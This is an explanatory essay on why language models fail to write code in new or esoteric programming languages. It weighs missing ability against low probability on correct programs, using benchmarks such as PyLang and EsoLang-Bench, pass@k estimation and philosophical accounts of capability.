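# When a language model fails in a new programming language: missing ability or too little probability on correct code

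## The question and the languages used to test it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write code far better in some programming languages than in others. Python, JavaScript and a few other languages make up most of the public code in training data, and the best models solve most short exercises in those languages on the first try. The same models can fail almost completely in an unfamiliar language, meaning one that is rare in the training data or missing from it.

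In *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running at its highest reasoning setting, solved all 80 short problems in Python. It solved only two of the same problems in Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands, even with the language's documentation in the prompt.

The problems were the same, so the model had a working method for each of them, at least in Python. One explanation for the failure is that an ability is missing. The model cannot turn the method into working Brainfuck, and a thousand further attempts would bring a thousand further failures. The other explanation is that the model can write a correct program, but gives correct programs so little probability that a single attempt seldom produces one. In that case the thousand attempts would turn up a few that work, and the remedy would be to make those few more likely. (Almost no text has a probability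 of exactly zero, so the border between the two depends on how rare a success may be before it stops counting.)

In *Syntax Without Semantics* (May 2026), Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs asked why models they had trained on a new language kept failing in it. They proposed the low-probability explanation as a hypothesis, writing that perhaps "the model can produce correct code but assigns insufficient probability to it". They tested it with training methods that shift probability toward correct programs.

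The answer matters in practice to a company with an in-house programming language. If the model lacks the ability, the company needs material to teach it. If the model just gives correct code too little probability, drawing more attempts and keeping those that pass the tests might be enough.

### How a model produces a program

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words, brackets and other short pieces of text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the program is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the software almost always draws the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes repeated attempts at a program differ more from each other.

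The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token of one particular correct program has a probability of 99%, the model writes exactly that program about 13% of the time when it is 200 tokens long, and 0.03% of the time when it is 800 tokens long. Many different programs solve the same problem, so the model's chance of success is the sum of their probabilities, called the correct-program probability, p. The example still illustrates how quickly success can become rare when the probability per token drops slightly or the program gets longer.

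Researchers test an attempt by running the program on inputs whose correct outputs they know, and usually count the problem as solved only if every output matches. A model's pass@1 is the share of problems it solves with one attempt each.

Training changes the probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct solutions that the researchers supply, which makes similar programs more likely. Preference tuning raises the probability of better outputs relative to worse ones for the same problem. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new attempts, software scores each one (for instance, by the share of tests passed), and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

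A better score after training could therefore mean that the training brought out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation, or that it taught the model something new. Knowing what the model could have learned about the language beforehand helps to tell these apart.

### A language that no model had seen

Existing languages make poor test material because if a model gets better at Python after fine-tuning, nobody can say how much of its skill comes from the new examples and how much from the billions of lines of Python in its original training data. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues therefore designed a new language, PyLang, which was in no model's training data when they ran their study. PyLang is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, so any problem that can be solved in Python can also be solved in PyLang.

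PyLang looks like C or JavaScript, with curly braces around blocks, semicolons after statements and the keyword `function` before each function definition. Its grammar is meant to be easy to learn, so that if a model learned it and still failed, the cause had to lie elsewhere. The design leaves out many conveniences. The only loop is `while`, the only built-in function is `len()`, which returns a length, and the language has no classes, exceptions, `break` or standard library.

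Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that counts the pairs of numbers in a list whose average equals the average of the whole list. With more descriptive names than theirs, a Python version takes nine lines:

```python
def count_pairs(numbers):
    size = len(numbers)
    target = 2 * sum(numbers)
    pairs = 0
    for left in range(size):
        for right in range(left + 1, size):
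            if size * (numbers[left] + numbers[right]) == target:
                pairs += 1
    print(pairs)
```

The same program in PyLang takes 22:

```
function count_pairs(numbers) {
  size = len(numbers);
  target = 0;
  k = 0;
  while (k < size) {
    target = target + 2 * numbers[k];
    k = k + 1;
  }
  pairs = 0;
  left = 0;
  while (left < size) {
    right = left + 1;
    while (right < size) {
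      if (size * (numbers[left] + numbers[right]) == target) {
        pairs = pairs + 1;
      }
      right = right + 1;
    }
    left = left + 1;
  }
  print(pairs);
}
```

Both programs use the same method, but the PyLang version replaces Python's `sum` with a loop and each `for` with a `while` that needs explicit code to advance its counter. Without the line `right = right + 1`, the PyLang program never stops.

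The example also omits the most tedious part, reading the input. In the tests, a PyLang program receives its whole input as one string, and PyLang has no `int()` to turn the characters "42" into the number 42. The program has to go through the string, compare each character with "0", "1" and so on up to "9", and build the number as it goes: first 4, then 4 × 10 + 2. One program from a fine-tuned model uses about 35 lines to split the input and read a single number, where Python needs only `n = int(input())`. Sorting an array takes another 15 to 25 lines. The authors estimate that PyLang solutions are three to five times as long as their Python equivalents.

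Some mistakes are also hard to notice. Reading an array position that holds nothing returns a huge negative number, and reading past the end of a string returns an empty string. The program keeps running and gives a wrong answer, where Python would have stopped with an error.

So PyLang only partly isolates the effect of unfamiliarity. A human programmer would also make more mistakes in it than in Python, and part of any gap between the two scores comes from the extra work of writing PyLang.

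The training set contains 2,250 problems in the style of Codeforces, a programming contest site, each with a verified solution in both Python and PyLang. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the Python solutions and another on the PyLang solutions, then compared the two. The PyLang copy could have learned its language only from the fine-tuning, while the Python copy had also seen Python in earlier training.

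The test set has 352 problems. Of these, 251 come from Codeforces and 101 from MBPP, a collection of simple utility tasks held out of the training set. There are only 771 test cases, a little over two per problem, so a wrong program may occasionally pass.

They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters (4B, 8B and 32B). They also prompted three commercial models without training them: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Qwen3 scored as follows before any fine-tuning, with the PyLang interpreter's source code in the prompt:

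| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in PyLang | PyLang answers with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.8% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.0% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

The 7.4% works out to 26 problems, of which 25 were simple MBPP tasks and one came from Codeforces.

These numbers fit either explanation. Most of the answers were not valid PyLang, so they don't show how much of the method the model may have got right. With zero successes in 352 single attempts, the average success rate could still be as high as about 0.85% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

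The commercial models did much better. With the interpreter and some sample code in the prompt, they solved 47% to 58% of the problems in PyLang, compared with 79% to 88% in Python. The question for these models is why they solved so many fewer problems in PyLang.

### Strange languages and merely new ones

PyLang is only one language, and a fairly conventional one. EsoLang-Bench, the source of the Brainfuck result, covers five esoteric languages, which are languages invented as puzzles or jokes. Sharma and Chopra, of the research lab Lossfunk, tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The table gives the best result for each language across all five models and all prompting methods, along with the number of public GitHub repositories tagged with that language. For comparison, 684,596 repositories are tagged with Python.

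| Language | How a program works | GitHub repositories | Best score (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a two-dimensional grid steer a pointer in four directions | 86 | 9 (11.2%) |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands move along a tape of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 5 (6.2%) |
| Shakespeare | A play, whose characters are variables and whose dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 | 2 (2.5%) |
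| Unlambda | Functions apply to other functions; there are no variables | 25 | 1 (1.2%) |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have a meaning | 125 | 0 |

The 80 problems come in four difficulty tiers of 20. Adding two integers is Easy, finding the nth Fibonacci number is Medium, and checking whether parentheses balance is Hard. The Extra-Hard tier has classics such as the Josephus problem, in which people in a circle drop out one by one until only one remains. A program has to pass six tests, and its output must match the expected output byte for byte.

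In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the Easy tier. Models did better on Easy problems than the overall scores suggest, and the best Befunge-98 result in that tier was nine out of 20.

Scarcity of code does not explain how the languages rank by score. Brainfuck has more than twenty times as many repositories as Befunge-98 but a lower best score. Repository counts are also only a rough proxy for training data, which companies keep private. When *EsoLang-Bench* came out in March 2026, its project site described training data for these languages as 5,000 to 100,000 times scarcer than for Python. The May 2026 revision gives a range of 340 to just over 60,000 times.

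The scores also apply only to a setup in which the model answers from a prompt and sees, at most, the results of a few failed attempts. In June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% on four of the five languages when it had a file editor, an interpreter and the chance to experiment.

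Esoteric languages are designed to be difficult, so a low score in one reflects both that difficulty and the model's unfamiliarity with the language. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, avoided this problem by choosing two practical languages that are unusual mainly because they are new. Gleam, a functional language, reached version 1 in March 2024. The compiler for MoonBit, a general-purpose language for cloud computing, came out in December 2024. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 repositories in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 21.5 million in Python.

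The researchers translated three sets of problems into both languages. HumanEval (154 problems) and MBPP (355) are standard and fairly easy. The researchers assembled the third set, McEval-Hard, from 227 harder problems. ChatGPT drafted the translations, but it did not know the languages either, so the drafts needed heavy correction by hand. Gleam's creator reviewed a sample of 50 Gleam translations and found no major fault.

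They then ran four models ten times on each problem: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen3 32B. On McEval-Hard, o3-mini had a pass@1 of 89% in Python. It still reached 84% in Haskell, which has about 155,000 repositories, less than a hundredth as many as Python. In MoonBit and Gleam, which are rarer still, it scored 1.1% and 0.2%. The other three models stayed below 1% in both of these new languages. All four models did better in Lua than in R on HumanEval and MBPP, although R has almost twice as many repositories. The researchers suggest this is because Lua is closer to Python.

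On the two easier sets, the models scored between 5% and 20% in Gleam and MoonBit. These scores are weak evidence that the models know the languages, because many of the tasks require hardly any knowledge of them. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a cube with side `l`. The prompt already contains the first line of the function in MoonBit, and the body `return l * l * l;` would also work in Java or Rust.

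The Gleam and MoonBit prompts, however, contained no documentation, so a model that had never seen the language had to guess its grammar. The PyLang and EsoLang-Bench prompts set out the rules of the language, and the models still failed. Most of the failed programs in Gleam and MoonBit broke the grammar, about two thirds for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini on Gleam. A lack of knowledge is the obvious explanation for the untrained scores in these two languages, and the low-probability explanation has less support there than in PyLang.

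### How long a language stays unfamiliar

The training data for GPT-4o and o3-mini ends in October 2023, before either Gleam or MoonBit had a stable release. The scores near zero come from these older models, and newer ones are more likely to have been trained on both languages.

The same thing happens with code libraries. *Option-GRPO* (November 2026) uses a benchmark of 12 libraries that were meant to be new to the models under test. By the study's recall threshold, nine were already familiar to GPT 5.5 and ten to Claude Opus 4.8. The study limited its comparison with current models to the two libraries that were unfamiliar to both. PyLang will also become familiar to models if its authors publish it as planned and the code enters training data.

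The newest models do well in languages that are rare but have a long history. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) introduced MultiLangBench, which requires a model to build the database engine SQLite from scratch. It covers 20 languages, including COBOL and Fortran. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* that the model passed 87.4% of the tests on average. Building SQLite is a far larger job than any problem in PyLang or EsoLang-Bench. However, the MultiLangBench score is an average over tests, while the other benchmarks count a problem as solved only if every test passes. COBOL also has decades of existing code.

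Near-total failure still occurs. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) deals with Form, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, none of the models in the study, including the largest, GLM-5.2 (756 billion parameters), wrote a syntactically valid program on the Instruct-100 test set. On a separate set of 32 self-contained problems closer to general symbolic programming, GLM-5.2 completed 40.6%, also without documentation. A model can therefore look incapable or fairly competent in the same language, depending on how much of the task requires idioms unique to that language.

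## What it means to give correct code too little probability

For one problem and one prompt, the correct-program probability p is a sum:

p = P(program 1) + P(program 2) + P(program 3) + …

The probability a model gives to correct code is the total probability of all the programs that pass every test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity for algebra problems in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They write it as the average result of a check that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

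Nobody can add up the whole sum because there are practically endless correct programs, since renaming a variable or swapping two independent lines turns one into another. Researchers instead estimate p by sampling attempts from the model and measuring the share that passes. If p is one in a million, a few hundred attempts will almost certainly all fail.

### Scoring one solution

A shortcut is to multiply the probabilities that the model gives each token of a program known to be correct. This works even when p is too small to estimate by sampling. However, the result is only one term of the sum, so it is a lower bound on p, and usually a very loose one.

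Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on PyLang, had it write programs, and scored those programs with the same model. The perplexity was 1.10, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of 91% per token. At that rate, a particular 300-token program has a probability of about 4 in 10 trillion. Yet the model solved more than a third of the test problems, because its successes were spread over a huge number of different programs.

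Models that reason before answering can reach the same program through many different reasoning texts, and p includes the probability from all of them. Scoring the program after only one such text, or after none, leaves out the rest.

Probability scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the same text. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study that compared the probabilities a model assigned to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". This comparison often gave better results than asking the model which sentence was correct. The same method could work for a PyLang loop with and without the line that advances its counter. It would show whether the model assigns higher probability to the correct version at that point, but not how often it writes a whole program correctly.

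Temperature also changes p. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a program has 20 places where, at temperature 1, the correct token has a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. The model then gets all 20 right 12% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of each correct token rises to 98.8% and that of the whole program to 78%. At temperature 2, each correct token falls to a probability of 75% and the whole program to 0.3%.

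Lowering the temperature makes the correct token less likely when the wrong token is the more likely one. A correct token at 40% falls to 31% at temperature 0.5, and at temperature zero the model never chooses it. All attempts are then identical, so p is either 0 or 1, and a failure doesn't show whether the correct program was almost as likely as the one generated or far less likely.

### Every program has some probability

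In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and draws every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any program, including a correct solution to every PyLang problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it writes a particular 200-token program with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

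If any probability above zero counted as ability, UNIFORM could program in every language. So could real language models, because under ordinary sampling they give almost every text a non-zero probability. Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, but the experimenter chooses the cutoff. The claim that a model can write correct code but rarely does is therefore trivially true unless one sets a limit on the number of attempts or the amount of training.

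If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 29 attempts if p is 10%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues count a model as capable of solving a problem if its success rate p is at least 12.5%, an average of one success in eight attempts. They count it as incapable if p is below about 2.3%, the highest success rate still plausible after 128 straight failures. They call problems in between "transitional".

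The lower threshold is debatable. In one example, they class the model as incapable when p is 0.24%, but it would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A limit of 128 attempts may suit a particular experiment or product, but it doesn't mark a change in the model.

Both explanations therefore depend on how many attempts are allowed. The low-probability explanation holds for a given problem if a single attempt is unreliable but at least one of the allowed attempts would probably succeed. The missing-ability explanation holds if all of them would probably fail. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a user who can make ten attempts has a 5% chance of solving the problem, and one who can make 1,000 has a 99.3% chance. The first user would say that the model can't solve the problem and the second that it can, even though they agree on the chance per attempt.

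This makes the choice partly a matter of convention, but how much it matters depends on the model. If p were above 1% on some problems and below one in a billion on all the others, any realistic budget of at least a few hundred attempts would lead to the same classification.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a model succeeds after fine-tuning with very little computing power, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. The amount of computing power needed could then measure how hard the ability is to elicit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering (changing the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. On that definition, success after preference tuning could never show that an ability had been latent.

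For programming languages, the content of the training matters as much as the amount. One example showing how to convert the characters "42" into a number takes very little training, but it may contain exactly what the model was missing. Training that only rewards the model's own successful programs is a cleaner test of whether the model already had the ability, because it shows the model no code from anyone else.

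Averages over many problems can hide the difference between the two explanations. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. In one case, the model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts, but none on all four. Both cases could have a success rate of 60%, but extra attempts help only in the second. Four attempts are too few to be sure which case applies, since a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all four 41% of the time.

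In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) average 1/p across problems instead of p, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds and 1/p is the expected number of attempts needed. If p is 50% on one problem and 0.1% on another, the average success rate is 25%, but the average number of attempts needed is 501. If the average number needed across a set of problems is 100, then 1,000 attempts per problem will leave at most 10% of the problems unsolved.

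### Small slips and missing idioms

A low p can come from many small risks of error or from one large one. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, such as reading a number or advancing a counter, and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right 82% of the time. With 40 such steps, it succeeds only 45% of the time, although it is no worse at any single step.

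Solutions in PyLang are much longer than in Python, so the model has more chances to slip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.5% of the test problems in Python and 58% in PyLang. If all its Python failures came from independent slips, equally likely on every problem, it would succeed between 51% and 67% of the time on code three to five times as long. Length alone could then explain the gap. But some of the Python failures probably came from choosing a wrong method, and longer code doesn't make those more likely, so the effect of length is likely to be smaller.

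Wang and colleagues tested the multiplication rule on invented algebraic systems. They measured how often models got single operations right and compared the product of those rates with the success rate on chains of two to five operations. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. But before training, the Llama and Gemma models they selected failed so often that their results clustered near zero, so the evidence for the rule comes mainly from Qwen and from the trained models.

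Errors in code are often correlated. PyLang, for example, has no `break` statement. Suppose a model assumes that it does in half its attempts, and keeps to the same assumption throughout each attempt. It will still get a program with five loops where `break` would be useful right half the time. If each loop instead had an independent 50% chance of error, only about 3% of attempts would succeed.

By contrast, a missing idiom can make a model fail every problem that requires it. In Python, `grid[2][3]` reads a cell in a table stored as a list of lists. PyLang can't run this double indexing, so a program has to store the table as one long list and calculate the position, as in `grid[2 * width + 3]`. A model that always writes `grid[2][3]` fails every problem that needs a table, however well it does everything else.

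The two cases lead to different predictions:

| | 40 steps, each 98% reliable | The same, but one needed idiom never appears |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45% | 0% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 99.7% | 0% |
| One attempt, with the other steps improved to 99% | 67% if all 40 improve | 0% |
| One attempt, after the model learns the idiom | 45% | 45% |

Here too, "never" means never within a given number of attempts. If the model uses the right form of indexing once in 1,000 attempts, p is about 0.05%, and a few thousand attempts would probably produce a working program.

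Reinforcement learning should help with small slips, because nearly half the attempts are already correct. But Huang and colleagues point out that, with pass/fail rewards, the basic method learns nothing from a batch of attempts with no successes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a single problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. An unmodified Qwen2.5 7B model stalled at a success rate of about 10%, while a copy that had first learned the correct derivation reached about 85%.

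Training a model on separate steps can also help it solve complete problems that it previously failed. Wang and colleagues trained their models only on single operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% then reached a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate among those was about 60%. They call this a new capability. But the models learned to solve the longer problems by getting better at operations they could already sometimes do, so one could equally call it elicitation. The two descriptions differ in whether "the ability" refers to the steps or to the complete solution.

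Failure to improve is weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the starting model needs at most six attempts, on average, to find the best answer, but a standard reinforcement learning method pushes the probability of that answer close to zero for a long time, even as the average reward rises. With pass/fail rewards on a single problem, the average reward is p, so it can't rise while p falls. It can if the reward is the share of tests passed, because training may shift probability from programs that pass all the tests to programs that pass most of them.

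### What counts as an ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does. Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form and has made a slip, whereas one who doesn't understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Omitting a counter in a PyLang loop looks like a slip, while never using the right form of indexing looks like missing knowledge.

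To find out whether a model lacks an ability or gives correct code too little probability, researchers can remove a suspected obstacle and test again. For example, babies stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they know about gravity and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Researchers tried to teach the chimpanzee Nim sign language because chimpanzees can't pronounce English. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. An equivalent test in PyLang would give the model a finished function for reading input. Success would show that the model could do the rest, while continued failure would show that reading input wasn't the only problem.

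Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They do not define it in terms of knowledge. A model may still fail to meet the standard because the test requires something irrelevant, because the model has too little computation, or because another process interferes. In one example, a model must decide whether glow sticks or jars were too big to fit. It favors the wrong answer after a few rounds of internal computation and the right one after more rounds, without further training.

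Interference seems to explain the failures in PyLang well. A bilingual child may struggle to find a word in one language because the word from the other gets in the way, and models similarly write `for` loops even when the prompt includes the PyLang rules. But one could excuse almost any failure by saying that conditions weren't ideal. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a cause of failure is incidental only if it lies in parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. It is hard to say whether habits from other languages meet this condition, because they produce the forbidden `for` loops but also the braces and semicolons that PyLang requires.

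Whether a failure counts as missing ability also depends on which ability we mean. PyLang's restrictions are incidental to finding a method that solves the problem, but coping with them is essential to writing PyLang.

Harding and Sharadin build on an old idea in philosophy, the conditional analysis. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person is able to do something when they would do it if they tried. For models, Harding and Sharadin replace trying with a test of what best explains the output. A model that adds 23 and 34 should give a different answer when one of the numbers changes, but the same answer when only the wording changes. A model that answers 57 because the prompt told it to say 57 fails this test. A model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under some set of conditions, including the prompt, temperature and sampling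 method.

A researcher could apply this to PyLang by changing one of the language's rules, for instance by renaming the keyword `function`. If the model's program stays the same, the model was probably writing something like JavaScript instead of attempting the language in the prompt.

This splits p into how often the model attempts PyLang and how often those attempts succeed. Two models could both have a p of 1%, one because it writes JavaScript 99% of the time but always gets PyLang right when it uses it, and the other because it always writes PyLang but gets it right only 1% of the time. On Harding and Sharadin's account, there is a strong case that the first model has the ability, although they would want to see attempts on a wide range of problems. There is no strong case for the second unless some other prompt or setting makes it reliable.

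One could object that 500 attempts would give the second model a 99.3% chance of success. Harding and Sharadin count the sampling method among the conditions, so perhaps a procedure that draws 500 programs and keeps one that passes should count too. But they also suggest treating especially complex surrounding software as part of a new model, and their account doesn't settle whether this procedure is a condition or part of a new model.

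They discuss another objection themselves. If training stopped a model from ever attempting a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would seem to have lost the ability. They therefore require that some action that would lead to success is practically available to the model, and they measure availability by the total probability of the texts that carry out the action. This again raises the question of how much probability is enough. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that replacing "would succeed if it tried" with a disposition to succeed when trying runs into some of the same problems.

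The encyclopedia article also distinguishes simple from intentional abilities. Someone who rolls a six was able to do so in a simple sense, but had no control over the result. Rolling 25 times gives a 99% chance of a six without adding any control, and repeated sampling from UNIFORM would be similar. A language model with a p of 1% is different. The problem in the prompt makes the right programs far more likely than they would be by chance, so the model has a good deal of control even though it usually fails.

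*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to define a capability. The first defines it relative to a specified set of inputs. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B solved about a quarter of the MBPP tasks in PyLang but almost none of the Codeforces problems, so it would have a partial capability on the MBPP tasks and hardly any on the Codeforces problems. Under the second, more permissive definition, a model has a capability if it contains a mechanism that can do the task, even if that mechanism is inactive. A model could then be able to write PyLang even if it gave correct code a probability of practically zero.

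There is some evidence that such hidden abilities exist. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. By altering the models' internal activity, they could produce small blue circles much earlier in training than ordinary prompts did. The result shows that an ability can be present before a prompt brings it out, but because these were simple models making tiny pictures, it is weak evidence of how often this happens in language models that write code.

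### Working code by another route

A model can also produce a correct program without writing it directly. When asked for a Brainfuck program, for example, it can write and run a Python program that prints the Brainfuck code. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra observed coding agents using this technique, called metaprogramming.

The choice between a missing ability and too little probability leaves out the case where a model writes a Python program that generates the Brainfuck, because p counts only Brainfuck that the model writes itself. The Python program could work nine times out of ten even if the chance of writing the Brainfuck directly is too small for any sampling budget. More direct attempts wouldn't help, and the model wouldn't need training to make correct Brainfuck more likely. However, if a model without tools drafts a solution in Python and then translates it in its reasoning, it still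 writes the final program, so p includes that route.

A correct result is still genuine if the model reaches it indirectly. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can be competent at addition using a method unlike any human's, as long as it works for new numbers and isn't a table of memorized sums. By the same standard, a program that generates working Brainfuck for new problems is evidence of an ability, but one that prints stored answers isn't. Harding and Sharadin's amended account also allows a model to succeed at one thing by trying to do another.

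A company that only needs finished programs may not care how the model produces them. An autocomplete tool has to suggest the next line as a programmer types, without running any code first, so it still depends on the model's ability to write the language directly.

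## Sampling many attempts and keeping any that pass

The most direct way to test the low-probability explanation is to draw more attempts. Researchers keep the model and the prompt fixed, draw n attempts at each problem and count the number c that pass.

### Estimating pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over all problems. Researchers could draw exactly k attempts and note whether any passed, but that gives only a yes or no for each problem, and the average is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced a better estimate. They drew more than k attempts and calculated what share of all possible groups of k would have contained a success:

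pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures. Suppose two of ten attempts pass. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of these contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Putting the measured success rate, c/n, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a result that is too low on average. This is because it amounts to choosing attempts with repeats allowed, and a group with repeats contains fewer different attempts. For example, if p is really 20%, pass@5 is 67%. Over many repetitions of a test with ten attempts, this calculation gives an average of 59%, while the formula above gives 67%.

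*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the attempts are independent draws from the same prompt and that n is reasonably large relative to k. The first assumption fails when a model reads the error messages from its last attempt before making the next one, so five rounds of revision are not the same as pass@5.

Chen and colleagues sampled 200 attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval problems from Codex, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on public Python code. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. On three problems printed in the paper, its success rates were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. At those rates, 100 attempts would almost certainly solve the 17% problem but would have a 39% chance of solving the 0.5% problem.

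### Picking the right attempt

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. This measures whether the model can write a correct program, but a user also has to pick it out from the other attempts. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a version of Codex further fine-tuned on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick an attempt that passed, and 44.5% when they picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token.

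Other ways of choosing an answer do no better at finding rare successes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to generate up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the share solved by the best method of choosing an answer without knowing the solution rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. One of the methods tested was a majority vote, which can't pick an answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

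A company that wants to use repeated sampling for its in-house language therefore needs good tests for each program before it starts. Without them, it may generate 1,000 programs and be unable to tell which one is correct.

### Two models with the same single-attempt score

Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. With eight attempts per problem, the first reaches 57% and the second stays at 10%.

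| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100% on a tenth of problems, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% on a tenth of problems, 0.01% on the rest | 10% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 67% |

The low-probability explanation fits the model in the top row on every problem, and the missing-ability explanation fits the model in the middle row on nine problems out of ten. A flat curve isn't conclusive, because the curve for the model in the bottom row looks almost the same up to 100 attempts as that of a model with no chance on most problems, but rises steeply later.

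*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) estimates both pass@k and the chance that all k attempts succeed. For eight attempts, the chance that all succeed is one in 100 million for the model with a 10% chance on every problem, and 10% for the model that always solves the same tenth of the problems.

### Eight attempts in five esoteric languages

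Sharma and Chopra ran this kind of test on EsoLang-Bench. They drew eight attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.8, with the language's documentation in the prompt but no solved examples. The scores for the two languages in which the models did best were:

| Model | Befunge-98, pass@1 | Befunge-98, pass@8 | Brainfuck, pass@1 | Brainfuck, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
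| o4-mini | 5.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.8% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

In Befunge-98, the number of problems GPT-5.4 solved rose from four to seven out of 80. No model solved anything in Whitespace or Shakespeare, and the only success in Unlambda was one problem solved by o4-mini. All the solved problems were in the Easy tier.

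Sharma and Chopra conclude that the low scores reflect a "real capability ceiling" and are not an artifact of sampling only once. The results partly support this. If GPT-5.4 had a 5% chance on every Befunge-98 problem, eight attempts would solve 34% of them. Even if its successes were spread evenly over only the 20 Easy problems, eight attempts would solve about 17 of those. It solved seven, so most of its successes must come from a handful of problems.

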